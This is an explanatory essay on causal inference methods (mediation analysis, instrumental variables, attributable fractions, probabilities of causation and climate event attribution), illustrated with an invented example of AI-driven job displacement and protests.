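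## Measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step

Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, using data on the cause, the step and the outcome. Suppose that towns where employers use AI heavily have more protests and more job losses than other towns. A government that wants less unrest needs to know how many of the extra protests are due to the lost jobs. If most are, wage insurance or retraining should help. If people are mainly angry about AI for other reasons, those programs will do little to reduce protests, even if they help the unemployed.

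### Multiplying two coefficients

In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny described a method that soon spread through the social sciences. It needs two regressions. Write $A$ for AI adoption (1 if heavy, 0 if not), $M$ for the percentage of workers displaced, and $Y$ for protests per 100,000 people:

$$M = m_0 + aA + u, \qquad Y = y_0 + dA + bM + v.$$

The first regression estimates how much adoption raises displacement ($a$). The second estimates how much each point of displacement adds to protest among towns with the same adoption ($b$), and how much adoption adds among towns with the same displacement ($d$). The indirect effect is the product $ab$, the direct effect is $d$, and

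$$\text{total effect} = d + ab.$$

If adoption displaces 2% of workers and each percentage point of displacement adds 0.2 protests, then adoption adds 0.4 protests through displacement. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of heat, income and war.

Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the cause affects the outcome at all. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, showed that this step is unnecessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel out. In an example from the 1970s, doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancies.

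The larger weakness is that the method assumes displacement has the same effect whether or not a town uses AI. That may well be false, because a worker who has lost a job may be angrier if a machine now does it.

### Definitions that don't depend on a regression

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed a more general approach in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). They defined the effects by what would have happened under different conditions, before choosing a statistical model.

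Write $M(1)$ for the displacement a town would have with heavy adoption and $M(0)$ for the displacement it would have without. Write $Y(1, m)$ for its protests with heavy adoption and displacement at $m$, and $Y(0, m)$ for its protests without heavy adoption at the same displacement. The letter $E$ stands for the average over all towns. The total effect is

$$TE = E[\,Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))\,].$$

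In words, it is how many more protests towns would have with heavy adoption than without, if displacement did whatever it would do in each case. The natural direct effect is

$$NDE = E[\,Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))\,],$$

the number of protests that adoption would add if every town somehow kept the displacement it would have had without AI. The natural indirect effect is

$$NIE = E[\,Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))\,],$$

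the number that would appear if towns did not adopt AI but suffered the displacement that adoption would have brought.

Here is an invented example. Protests per 100,000 people follow

$$Y = 1 + 0.5A + 0.2M + 0.1AM,$$

and adoption raises displacement from 4% to 6%. The last term makes each point of displacement provoke more protest where AI is in heavy use. The definitions call for four numbers.

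| | Displacement at 4% | Displacement at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Without heavy adoption | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| With heavy adoption | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Adoption raises a town's protests from 1.8 to 3.3, an increase of 1.5. The direct effect is $2.7 - 1.8 = 0.9$ and the indirect effect is $2.2 - 1.8 = 0.4$, which add up to 1.3. The remaining 0.2 appears only when a town has both heavy adoption and the two extra points of displacement.

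The natural indirect effect through displacement is 27% of the total effect. But a government may want to know how many protests it would prevent by ensuring that nobody lost a job when employers adopted AI. It would prevent $3.3 - 2.7 = 0.6$ protests, or 40% of the total effect. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that printed either one without explaining what it measures would mislead its readers. The older method, which omits the interaction between the two causes, would typically give a figure between these two. If half the towns adopted AI and displacement varied equally in both halves, it would estimate an effect of 0.5 protests through displacement and a direct effect of 1.0.

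### Why randomizing the cause is not enough

We know the equation in the example, but with real data we would have to estimate it, and two of the four numbers in the table never occur. No town has both heavy adoption and the displacement it would have had without adoption. Robins and Greenland pointed out that seeing both would require observing the same people with and without the cause.

Imai and colleagues proved that researchers can still estimate the average effects if two conditions hold, which they call sequential ignorability. First, among towns with the same measured background, adoption must be as good as random. Second, among towns with the same measured background and the same adoption, displacement must be as good as random, so nothing unmeasured may affect both displacement and protest.

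An experiment can guarantee the first condition. Suppose a government tosses a coin for each town and pays employers in the winning towns to adopt AI. The total effect of 1.5 is then trustworthy, but the coin toss does not determine which towns within each group lose the most jobs.

Suppose a recession hits some towns harder than others. It puts people out of work, and it also leads to cuts in public services, which bring people out to protest whether or not they have lost a job. Of two towns without heavy adoption, one has the average 4% displacement and 1.8 protests, and the other, which the recession hit harder, has 5% and 2.0. A researcher who has no data on the recession concludes that a point of displacement adds 0.2 protests. But displacement added only 0.1, and the service cuts added the other 0.1.

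The true coefficient on $M$ is therefore 0.1. The coin toss spread the recession evenly across adopting and non-adopting towns, so the total effect is still 1.5, and the average town actually follows

$$Y = 1.4 + 0.7A + 0.1M + 0.1AM.$$

The direct effect is now 1.1, displacement alone accounts for 0.2, and the two together for 0.2. The researcher has doubled the indirect effect and could not detect the mistake from the experiment's data.

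EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, shows the same error in a simulation of a million people. The cause raises the mediator by 0.2, and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.1, so the true indirect effect is 0.02. A hidden trait raises both the mediator and the outcome. Although the simulation assigns the cause at random, the product of coefficients is 0.22, eleven times the true effect.

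John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha made this case to psychologists in 2010, and added a second problem that remains even without a hidden factor. Suppose that adoption displaces 4% of workers in half the towns and nobody in the rest, an average of 2%, and that each percentage point of displacement adds 0.3 protests in half the towns and 0.1 in the rest, an average of 0.2. The averages multiply to 0.4 protests. But if the towns that lose jobs are also the ones where job loss provokes more protest, the true average is half of $4 \times 0.3$, which is 0.6. If the other towns lose the jobs, it is half of $4 \times 0.1$, which is 0.2. Even perfect experiments on each link could not distinguish these cases, because both have the same averages.

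Unmeasured mediators can also bias the estimate. AI adoption might displace some workers and frighten those who keep their jobs, and towns with more displacement probably have more fear. A researcher who measures only displacement will then attribute the effects of fear to displacement. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis.

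Measuring a factor that affects both the intermediate step and the outcome doesn't always help, because the cause under study may have changed that factor. For example, heavy AI adoption might weaken a town's unions, and weak unions might lead to both more layoffs and fewer organized protests. Union strength would then be both a confounder of displacement and protest and a consequence of adoption. Imai and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, even with perfect data on unions. Researchers can get an answer only by assuming something more, such as that adoption has the same direct effect at every level of displacement.

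Bullock and Green returned to the subject in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, where they complain that researchers have largely ignored decades of such criticism. Political scientists seem to have taken note of it, but many turned to a simpler test that has its own problems. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading journals. Of the 161 that tested a mechanism quantitatively, only 16 used formal mediation analysis. Far more tested whether the cause affected the mediator and, if it did, treated that as support for the path.

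In an experiment in Chile, researchers sent randomly chosen students on an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The students came out with stronger emotions and more support for democratic institutions, and the researchers concluded that emotion was an important path for the tour's effect on that support. They may be right, but the students could also have changed their minds because of facts they learned, and the emotions could have had no effect on their views.

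Blackwell and colleagues prove that this test cannot establish a path. If a study found that AI adoption raised both job loss and protest, it would not show that job loss caused the protest. The test can rule out a path, but only on the assumption that the cause never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different people. AI doesn't fit that assumption because it also creates some jobs, so a study that found no average effect on job loss would not rule out a path through job loss.

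### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers can't check for a factor they haven't measured, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. In the protest example, they would ask how much of the apparent 0.2 per point of displacement is due to the recession.

| Due to the recession | Direct | Through displacement | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
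| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Someone who thinks the recession explains a quarter of the link between displacement and protest can still believe that displacement itself contributes to protest, but they have little reason to if they think the recession explains nearly all of the link.

Imai and colleagues test how much an estimated indirect effect depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. They use the correlation, $\rho$, between the parts of the mediator and the outcome that the regressions leave unexplained. If the assumption holds, $\rho$ is zero. They re-estimate the indirect effect across the other possible values of $\rho$ and look for the value at which the effect falls to zero.

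They tried it on a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched local news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 on a seven-point scale, and 0.51 of that appeared to pass through greater concern for public order. The indirect effect disappears only if $\rho$ reaches $-0.68$, although $-0.49$ is enough to put it in doubt after allowing for sampling error. To explain the effect away, a hidden factor would therefore have to push concern for order and tolerance of the Klan strongly in opposite directions. Political ideology is the obvious candidate, but conservatives tend to care more about order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Ideology would push both in the same direction, so it would hide the indirect effect and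 could not have created it.

This is reassuring about the path, though less so about the experiment. The total effect of 0.54 was itself statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In the protest example, the recession is a hidden factor that pushes displacement and protest in the same direction. The estimated indirect effect is positive, so the recession could produce that estimate even if no indirect effect exists. Anyone who reports an indirect effect of AI should say how strong a recession would need to be to account for the whole estimate.

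Imai, Keele and Dustin Tingley extended the estimates and the sensitivity analysis to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a town had a riot. Software for the method is free, so there is little reason to leave out the check. The check doesn't handle factors that the cause itself changes, like the unions above. Researchers also have to judge how large a $\rho$ is plausible, because the data contain no information about it.

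### Asking for less with the controlled direct effect

Often a policymaker doesn't need to know how much passes through a step, only how much harm would remain if somebody fixed that step at a chosen level. The controlled direct effect answers this:

$$CDE(m) = E[\,Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)\,].$$

The controlled direct effect is the difference that AI adoption makes when displacement is set to $m$ in every town, whether or not the town adopts AI. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins was already studying such effects in 1986.

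In the original example, the controlled direct effect is $0.5 + 0.1m$. With displacement at 4% in every town, AI adds 0.9 protests. If a job guarantee reduced displacement to zero, AI would still add 0.5.

Subtracting this 0.5 from the total of 1.5 gives 1.0, which is more than the indirect effect of 0.4, or 0.6 with the interaction. The 1.0 also includes the extra anger that AI adds among the 4% who would have lost their jobs without AI, because a job guarantee removes that anger too. According to *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024), the difference between the total and the controlled direct effect is not in general an indirect effect.

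Pearl shows how much the two kinds of direct effect can differ with the example of a patient who takes aspirin only to treat headaches caused by a drug. The drug works only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would not take aspirin, and without aspirin the drug has no benefit. But if a doctor prescribed aspirin regardless, the drug would work.

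Estimating the controlled direct effect requires weaker assumptions. Researchers can adjust for measured factors that the cause has changed, such as union strength, if they use methods designed for this. They must still measure everything that affects both displacement and protest.

### Changing the intermediate step itself

The most direct way to deal with hidden factors is to randomize the mediator too. A government could randomly choose some towns for subsidized AI and, in a separate draw, some for a job guarantee. Comparing the four resulting groups gives the controlled direct effect of AI with and without the guarantee, and a recession can't bias it because both policies were assigned at random.

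Such an experiment does not give the natural effects, for the reason Robins and Greenland identified. It also has to change displacement and nothing else, and Bullock, Green and Ha thought researchers could rarely be sure that it did. A job guarantee gives people an income, but it also gives them a reason to trust the government and less free time to protest. Any of these could explain a fall in protests.

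Bullock and Green's alternative is to vary the cause and leave the mediator alone. Half of the subsidized employers could get the money on condition that they dismiss nobody. If protest rose just as much in their towns, displacement would be an unlikely path. This avoids having to estimate the effect of displacement on protest, although Blackwell and colleagues warn that such designs also depend on strong assumptions. (Employers who can't dismiss staff might cut wages, for example.)

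Nobody is likely to run experiments like these on riots, but sometimes an existing policy or structure has already interrupted one of the paths, as dams did in the climate dispute.

### Rain and war as a hidden mediation claim

Poor countries have more civil wars, but a corrupt government can cause both the poverty and the war, and the fear of war can itself damage an economy. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rain to get around this. In the median African country farmers irrigate only 1% of cropland, so a dry year damages the economy, and no war or government can cause a dry year. Economists call a variable used like this an instrument. The calculation is

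$$\text{effect of growth on conflict} = \frac{\text{effect of rain on conflict}}{\text{effect of rain on growth}}.$$

Miguel and colleagues found that in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, a drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about 12 percentage points. In an average year 27% of countries had a conflict, so this is an increase of nearly half.

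The division works only if rain affects conflict solely through growth, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. In mediation terms, the direct effect of rain must be zero. Miguel and colleagues did not present their study as a mediation analysis, but it depends on a stronger assumption about mediation than most mediation analyses make.

In the protest example, suppose a researcher wrongly assumes that AI adoption affects protest only through displacement. Adoption adds 1.5 protests and 2 points of displacement, so each point appears to add $1.5 / 2 = 0.75$ protests. The true figure is 0.2 without heavy adoption and 0.3 with it. The estimate is too high because it also includes all of AI's effects on protest through other paths.

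Miguel and colleagues knew that rain might affect conflict in ways other than through the economy. Heavy rain can make it hard for armies to move, so they checked whether rain reduced the length of usable roads, and found no effect. In the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*, the economist Jed Friedman called this check suggestive but not definitive. In Zambia, where he worked, a heavy rainy season cuts off whole districts for months.

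Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, used irrigation dams in India to test the assumption that rain affects riots only through income. Farmers downstream from a dam have water whether or not it rains, and Duflo and Pande had already found in *Dams* that these districts are less vulnerable to a lack of rain. If the assumption holds, rain should have much less effect on riots there. Sarsons found that income in those districts did depend less on rain, but that rain was still linked to religious riots. In an early abstract, which Nielsen reproduced in *Rainfall*, she described the link as equally strong in the downstream districts. Perhaps rain also affects riots by keeping people indoors, even when they are angry.

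Friedman raised some doubts about this test as well. Riots might spread from districts that depend on rain to their neighbors below the dams, which would produce the same pattern. Sarsons also compared riots with rain in the same year, while Miguel and colleagues' main result concerns conflict the year after the rain, when people are no longer staying home because of the weather. Findings about religious riots in India also may not apply to civil wars in Africa.

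Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2021), in *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, ran a similar test in Indonesia with the opposite result. Low rainfall in the growing season reduced harvests and increased conflict, and irrigation weakened the link between rain and conflict. Hydropower dams, which don't water fields, did not weaken it, so it is unlikely that dams reduce conflict for some unrelated reason. This is good evidence that farm income is one path from rain to conflict. The exclusion restriction requires it to be the only path, which a weaker link does not show.

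The strongest reason for doubt came from outside the study of conflict. Other researchers had used weather as an instrument for different variables, and they can't all be right that weather affects outcomes only through the variable they chose. In *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, up from 137 in the draft that Andrew Gelman's statistics blog discussed in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020). Each is a possible second path from weather to the outcome. Most will be harmless for any given study, because they won't affect the outcome it measures. But Mellon calculated that many violations of the single-path assumption were large enough to overturn published results.

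Gallen and Raymond (2021) argue in *Broken Instruments* that every successful use of an instrument gives readers a new reason to distrust its other uses. Controlling for all the other paths from the instrument to the outcome doesn't always solve the problem, since these controls can introduce new bias.

Antonio Ciccone pointed out that rainfall tends to return to normal, so a fall in rain since last year may mean a drought now or an unusually wet year before. In *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, he argued that temporary losses of income may lower the risk of conflict. Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their result holds when they use the level of rainfall, although it is slightly weaker. An instrument can also stop working, and they conceded that rain no longer predicted economic growth in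 Africa after 1999. Even before that, the link was weaker than economists now like to see. Its F-statistic, a measure of how well the instrument predicts growth, was about 4.5, below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

### Treating an AI release as if it acted through one path

A researcher studying AI and unrest could easily repeat the rainfall design with the release of an AI model in place of rain. They would compare protest before and after the release, or between more and less exposed towns, and attribute the difference to displaced workers. ChatGPT's launch is the obvious release to choose, even though interest rates were rising at the same time.

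Even if nothing else had happened that year, the launch would have acted through many paths. Pupils started using the chatbot for homework. Investors put money into data centers, which annoyed people who lived near the sites. Newspapers ran stories about the end of office work, and some readers believed them. Any of these could affect protest without anyone losing a job, and a study that ignores them will overstate the effect of displacement on protest, as the calculation that gave 0.75 did.

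Rain is a better instrument than an AI release. Researchers took decades to find the 194 variables Mellon lists, whereas the other paths by which an AI release could affect an outcome are obvious from the start. Rainfall also varies by district and year, while a release reaches most of the world on one day. By Gallen and Raymond's argument, each study that finds that ChatGPT changed something new, such as freelance pay or the quality of school essays, is also a reason to doubt any other study that treats the launch as acting through a single variable.

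A researcher can avoid the exclusion restriction by estimating only the release's total effect on protest, through all paths together, which requires just a fair comparison. For the path through jobs, the best hope is to find people whose jobs are protected from the release, as dams in India helped protect incomes from changes in rainfall. Civil servants in some countries are very hard to dismiss. If protest after a release rose as much in towns full of civil servants as in equally exposed towns full of private office workers, displacement would be an unlikely explanation. Friedman's doubt about Sarsons applies here too. Displacement could still raise protest in the civil-service towns, because protests spread from town to town and civil servants have children who are looking for work.

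Researchers can also learn from interruptions to other paths. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Italians who couldn't get around the block lost the tool but kept reading the same news about AI as everyone else. Comparing Italy with neighboring countries over those weeks could help separate the effects of using a chatbot from the effects of hearing about it, but it could show almost nothing about layoffs, which take longer than four weeks.

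## Dividing a harm among causes that interact

People who accept that AI contributes to unrest usually want to know how much of it is due to AI. Even with perfect data, a researcher might have no single answer, because some of the unrest may occur only when two causes are present together.

Imagine many similar countries. In some, AI has displaced many workers, some are in recession, and some have both problems. The table gives the chance, which we invented, that such a country has serious unrest in a given year.

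| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-driven displacement | 2% | 4% |
| AI-driven displacement | 4% | 10% |

Each cause alone adds two percentage points. Together they add eight, perhaps because people who lose their jobs to software in a recession can't find new ones. Assume for now that these are true causal risks, so that a country that got rid of one cause would move to the matching cell.

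In a country with both problems, ending the displacement would cut the risk from 10% to 4%, removing 60% of it. Ending the recession instead would also remove 60%, so the two shares add up to 120%.

The two shares correctly sum to more than 100%. Four of the ten points exist only when both causes are present, so ending either cause removes them, and both shares include them. Ending both causes would remove only 80% of the risk, because two of the ten points are there without either cause. The same kind of interaction left 0.2 protests unassigned in the mediation example. The standard case in medicine is lung cancer among people who smoked and worked with asbestos, where the two shares also sum to more than 100%, as Greenland and Robins (1988) point out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*.

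### The attributable fraction

Each 60% is an attributable fraction, the share of the risk that ending one cause alone would remove. With $p_1$ for the risk with the cause and $p_0$ for the risk without it,

$$AF = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{1}{RR}, \qquad RR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

$RR$ is the relative risk, here $10/4 = 2.5$. With confounding, the number the formula gives no longer measures what its name suggests.

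AI's share also depends on the conditions around it. Where there is no recession, ending AI-driven displacement cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, so AI's share is 50% rather than 60%. Greenland and Robins give the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. If everybody ate a diet low in phenylalanine, the share of disability due to the gene would approach zero, even though nobody's genes had changed. An estimate of AI's share of unrest in one country during a recession is therefore a poor guide to its share in another country, or in the same country after a recovery.

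Shares can also overlap without adding up to more than 100%. With 25 countries in each cell of the table, an average of five of the hundred have unrest in a year. There would be three without AI-driven displacement, and also three without recessions, so each cause has a share of 40%. Those shares add up to 80%, but ending both problems would leave two cases of unrest, a cut of only 60%. For this reason, Tucker's estimate that interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment does not mean that AI explains the other three quarters. Similarly, an expert who puts climate's influence on conflict risk at 5% does not have to attribute the other 95% to other causes.

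Timing causes a different problem. Greenland and Robins imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, and we know from a perfect comparison group that 18 would have done so anyway. The attributable fraction is $6/24$, or 25%. The radiation may have given six men leukemia and done nothing to the others. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it harmed all 24 men, and the six extra cases are men who would otherwise have fallen ill just after the study ended. The data would be the same either way, so we could not learn which happened from a larger study.

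Greenland and Robins call the 25% the excess fraction. They call the share of cases in which the exposure played any part the etiologic fraction. Someone who asks how much unrest is due to AI could mean either one. If AI brings a riot forward from October to March of the same year, it plays a part in the riot but adds nothing to the year's total.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

An attributable fraction describes a risk, whereas an argument about blame begins with something that has already happened. For that, Pearl defined the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a harm that did occur would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the harm in a case where both were absent. Write $A = 1$ if a country has AI-driven displacement and $U = 1$ if it has unrest. Write $U_1$ for whether it would have unrest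 with displacement and $U_0$ for whether it would without. Then

$$PN = P(U_0 = 0 \mid A = 1, U = 1), \qquad PS = P(U_1 = 1 \mid A = 0, U = 0).$$

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about these probabilities, which no one can observe directly. Two conditions are enough to pin them down. One, exogeneity, means that there is no confounding. The other, monotonicity, means that the cause never prevents the harm in anybody. Under both conditions, for countries in recession,

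$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.10} = 0.6, \qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} = \frac{0.06}{0.96} \approx 0.06.$$

If a country with both a recession and AI displacement has had unrest, there is a 60% chance that it would have stayed calm without the displacement. But if a country in recession is calm and has no displacement, displacement would cause unrest only about 6% of the time. Someone could therefore be right to blame AI for past riots and still be wrong to predict riots wherever AI displaces workers during a recession.

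The probability of necessity has the same formula as the attributable fraction only under the two conditions, and one of them, monotonicity, is doubtful for AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 countries in recession would have unrest with displacement and 40 would have it without. If displacement never prevents unrest, those 40 are among the 100, and the other 60 owe their unrest to displacement, so the probability of necessity is 0.6. But automation can also make goods and services cheaper, which might keep some countries calm. In the extreme case, it prevents unrest in all 40 and causes it in 100 other countries. None of those 100 would have had unrest without it, so the probability of necessity is 1. The risks are 10% and 4% in both cases, so from them alone we can conclude only that the probability of necessity lies between 0.6 and 1. The probability of sufficiency lies between 0.06 and about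 0.10. Researchers who know part of the causal structure can narrow such ranges, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

If exogeneity fails, the true probability of necessity can be higher or lower than the estimate. If the countries with displacement were already more troubled, and would have had a 6% risk without it, the probability drops to $(0.10 - 0.06)/0.10 = 0.4$ (assuming monotonicity). Tian and Pearl's example goes in the other direction. In an experiment on an invented drug, 16 of 1,000 patients who took it died, against 14 of 1,000 who didn't, so the drug seems to account for only an eighth of the deaths among users. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died, so the drug looks protective.

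Together, the two sets of data prove that the drug killed both of the users who died. The experiment shows that if none of the 2,000 patients in the second group had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. Since 28 patients who avoided the drug did die, no user would have died without it. The numbers are contrived, but they show why a trial that finds a small average effect doesn't settle who was harmed. For AI and unrest, researchers have no trial to combine with their observations.

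### Splitting the extra risk equally

Some people want shares that add up to the total harm. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team whose members are worth more together than apart. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining.

If the displacement comes first, it raises the risk from 2% to 4%, and the recession then adds six points. If the recession comes first, it adds two points and the displacement adds six. Averaging the two orders gives each cause

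$$\frac{2 + 6}{2} = 4$$

of the eight extra points. That is 40% of the total risk for each, with 20% left for whatever causes unrest in countries that have neither problem.

The split is fair in the sense that it treats the causes alike, but it doesn't match the effect of any policy. Ending the displacement lowers the risk by six points if the recession continues and by two if it doesn't, never by the four points the split assigns to AI. The split also depends on how a researcher lists the causes. If the recession is counted as two causes, unemployment and budget cuts, and the four joint points need both of those as well as AI, then AI's share of the joint points falls from a half to a third. Its total falls from 4 points to about 3.3, even though the risks themselves are the same.

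| Question about a country with both problems, unless stated otherwise | Figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the risk would go if only the AI-driven displacement ended? | Attributable fraction | 60% |
| How much would go if both problems ended? | Attributable fraction for both | 80% |
| It had unrest. Would it have stayed calm without the displacement? | Probability of necessity | At least 0.6 |
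| Another country, in recession but without displacement, is calm. Would displacement have brought unrest? | Probability of sufficiency | About 0.06 |
| How should the causes share the extra risk if neither gets special treatment? | Shapley split | 4 points each |

A minister deciding whether to slow automation during a slump needs the first row, and a court needs the third. The last row suits a levy on several industries, where the shares must add up to the total bill and nobody has a better rule for dividing it.

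### How climate scientists attribute a single heatwave

In the summer of 2003 a heatwave killed thousands of people in Europe. The physicist Myles Allen had just proposed a way to estimate how much of the risk of such an event was due to human activity. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines this measure, the fraction of attributable risk, as one minus the ratio of the event's probability without human influence to its probability with it. It is the same measure as the attributable fraction.

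Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of such a hot summer. They chose a threshold for average summer temperature that Europe had crossed only in 2003 since records began in 1851, then used climate simulations with and without human influence to estimate how often a summer would cross it. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The central estimate was a fourfold increase, which attributes 75% of the risk to human influence, with a range of 50% to 90%, according to Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*.

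*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, by Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), argues that such a fraction can be read as a probability of necessity. This is the probability that the heatwave would not have happened without emissions, which goes further than saying that emissions raised the odds. The reading requires two conditions, and both are plausible here. The scientists set the level of greenhouse gases in the simulation themselves, so nothing can confound it, and extra greenhouse gas seems unlikely to prevent a heatwave. Hannart and colleagues used illustrative figures from within the published ranges, with one such summer in 1,250 years without emissions and one in 125 with them. The probability of necessity is then 0.9 and the probability of sufficiency 0.007. They compare this to a man who fires a gun in a seemingly empty place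 and hits somebody a kilometer away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, although a shot like that would nearly always miss.

The answer depends heavily on how one defines the event. If the event is "at least one such heatwave in 200 years", both probabilities are about 0.8, because a long enough period gives a warmer climate many chances to produce one. The period also matters for unrest. Suppose that a country in recession has a 10% risk of unrest each year with displacement and a 4% risk without it, independently from one year to the next. Over ten years, the chance of unrest at least once is about 65% with displacement and 34% without. The probability of necessity falls from 0.6 to about 0.49, and the probability of sufficiency rises from 0.06 to about 0.48. A researcher who picks the period after seeing the riots can therefore change the result substantially.

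Climate simulations simplify the real climate, and scientists can afford only a limited number of runs, but researchers studying AI have nothing like them.

An alternative is to take the unusual weather pattern that led to an event as given and estimate how much worse climate change made the event. Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, calls this the storyline approach. It avoids estimating probabilities for a whole class of events. *The concept of spectrally nudged storylines for extreme event attribution* (Feser and Shepherd, 2025) describes how to make the estimate by forcing a model to follow the observed winds, once in today's climate and once in a cooler one.

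The Russian heatwave of 2010 shows how the two approaches differ. On the probabilistic account, warming made a July that hot three times as likely, though it contributed only 1°C of the 5°C by which the month exceeded the 1960s average. On the storyline account, the heat peaked in early August at 10°C above a more recent average, and warming contributed 2°C of that, rising to 4°C south of Moscow. So warming accounts for about two thirds of the risk but only a fifth of the heat. Both can be true because a small shift in the average makes rare extremes much more common. For an event three standard deviations from the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, Shepherd notes, the relative change in frequency is about nine times the relative change in size.

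Somebody could write a storyline for AI by taking the recession and the state of politics as given and asking how a particular protest would have gone without AI. This requires checking each link in the causal chain, with more caution than in climate science, where the effect of warmer air on a heatwave is known from physics. Feser and Shepherd cite the view that the storyline approach protects against missing a real effect, while the probabilistic approach protects against claiming a false one. Protection against false claims seems more valuable when people are already quick to blame a technology.

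### Why a figure for a drought does not carry over to a war

If warming has made a flood ten times more likely and the flood comes, past emissions did not necessarily cause 90% of the damage. An article in *Nature* concluded that one could attribute that share to emissions, as quoted in The Breakthrough Institute's *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather*. The Breakthrough Institute is an advocacy organization, but its objection to this conclusion is sound. If a flood is defined as a river rising above five meters, the river might have reached 4.8 meters without warming and ruined most of the same houses. According to Brown (2023), in *When the fraction of attributable risk does not inform the impact*, the fraction of an event's risk due to warming equals the share of damage due to warming only if there would have been no damage below the threshold. Otherwise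 it is better to compare the expected damage with and without warming over all possible river levels.

*On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events* (Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues, 2022) examines 26 July 2006, when heat killed about 60 people in London. The fraction of risk attributable to climate change was 46% to 67% for a day that hot, but 37% to 50% for a day with that many heat deaths. Deaths don't rise in proportion to temperature, and they can lag behind it.

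Between a drought and a war, the gap is far wider, because a war has so many other causes. Say that warming has doubled the chance of a drought like Syria's, so that the probability of necessity for the drought is 0.5. Now suppose that a drought raises the yearly chance of civil war from 5% to 7.5%. If a drought and a war both occur, the chance that the war needed the drought is

$$\frac{7.5 - 5}{7.5} \approx 0.33.$$

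If warming affects war only through drought, and the two steps are independent, the chance that the war would not have happened without the warming is $0.5 \times 0.33$, or about 17%. A headline attributing half of the war to climate change would give a figure three times too high. It would be a similar mistake to show that AI caused half of a town's layoffs and then attribute half of the town's riots to it.

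### When either cause would have been enough

Change one thing in the invented example, so that either problem alone raises the risk to 10% and having both adds nothing more.

| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-driven displacement | 2% | 10% |
| AI-driven displacement | 10% | 10% |

In a country with both, ending only the displacement or only the recession now changes nothing. Each attributable fraction is zero, though ending both would still remove 80% of the risk. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. The Shapley split is $(8 + 0)/2 = 4$ points for each cause, as before. This is a serious objection to using the split for policy, because it is the same whether acting on AI alone would remove most of the risk or none of it.

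Greenland and Robins give the example of a First World War soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even if the shell would otherwise have killed him.

Courts have the same difficulty. Under the usual legal test, "but for" causation, a defendant caused an injury if it would not have happened without the defendant's actions. The test works well in the first version of the example, although both causes can meet it for the same riot. It fails in the second, where either defendant alone would have brought about the harm, so neither meets the test. American courts have long made an exception for such cases and hold both parties responsible, for instance when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

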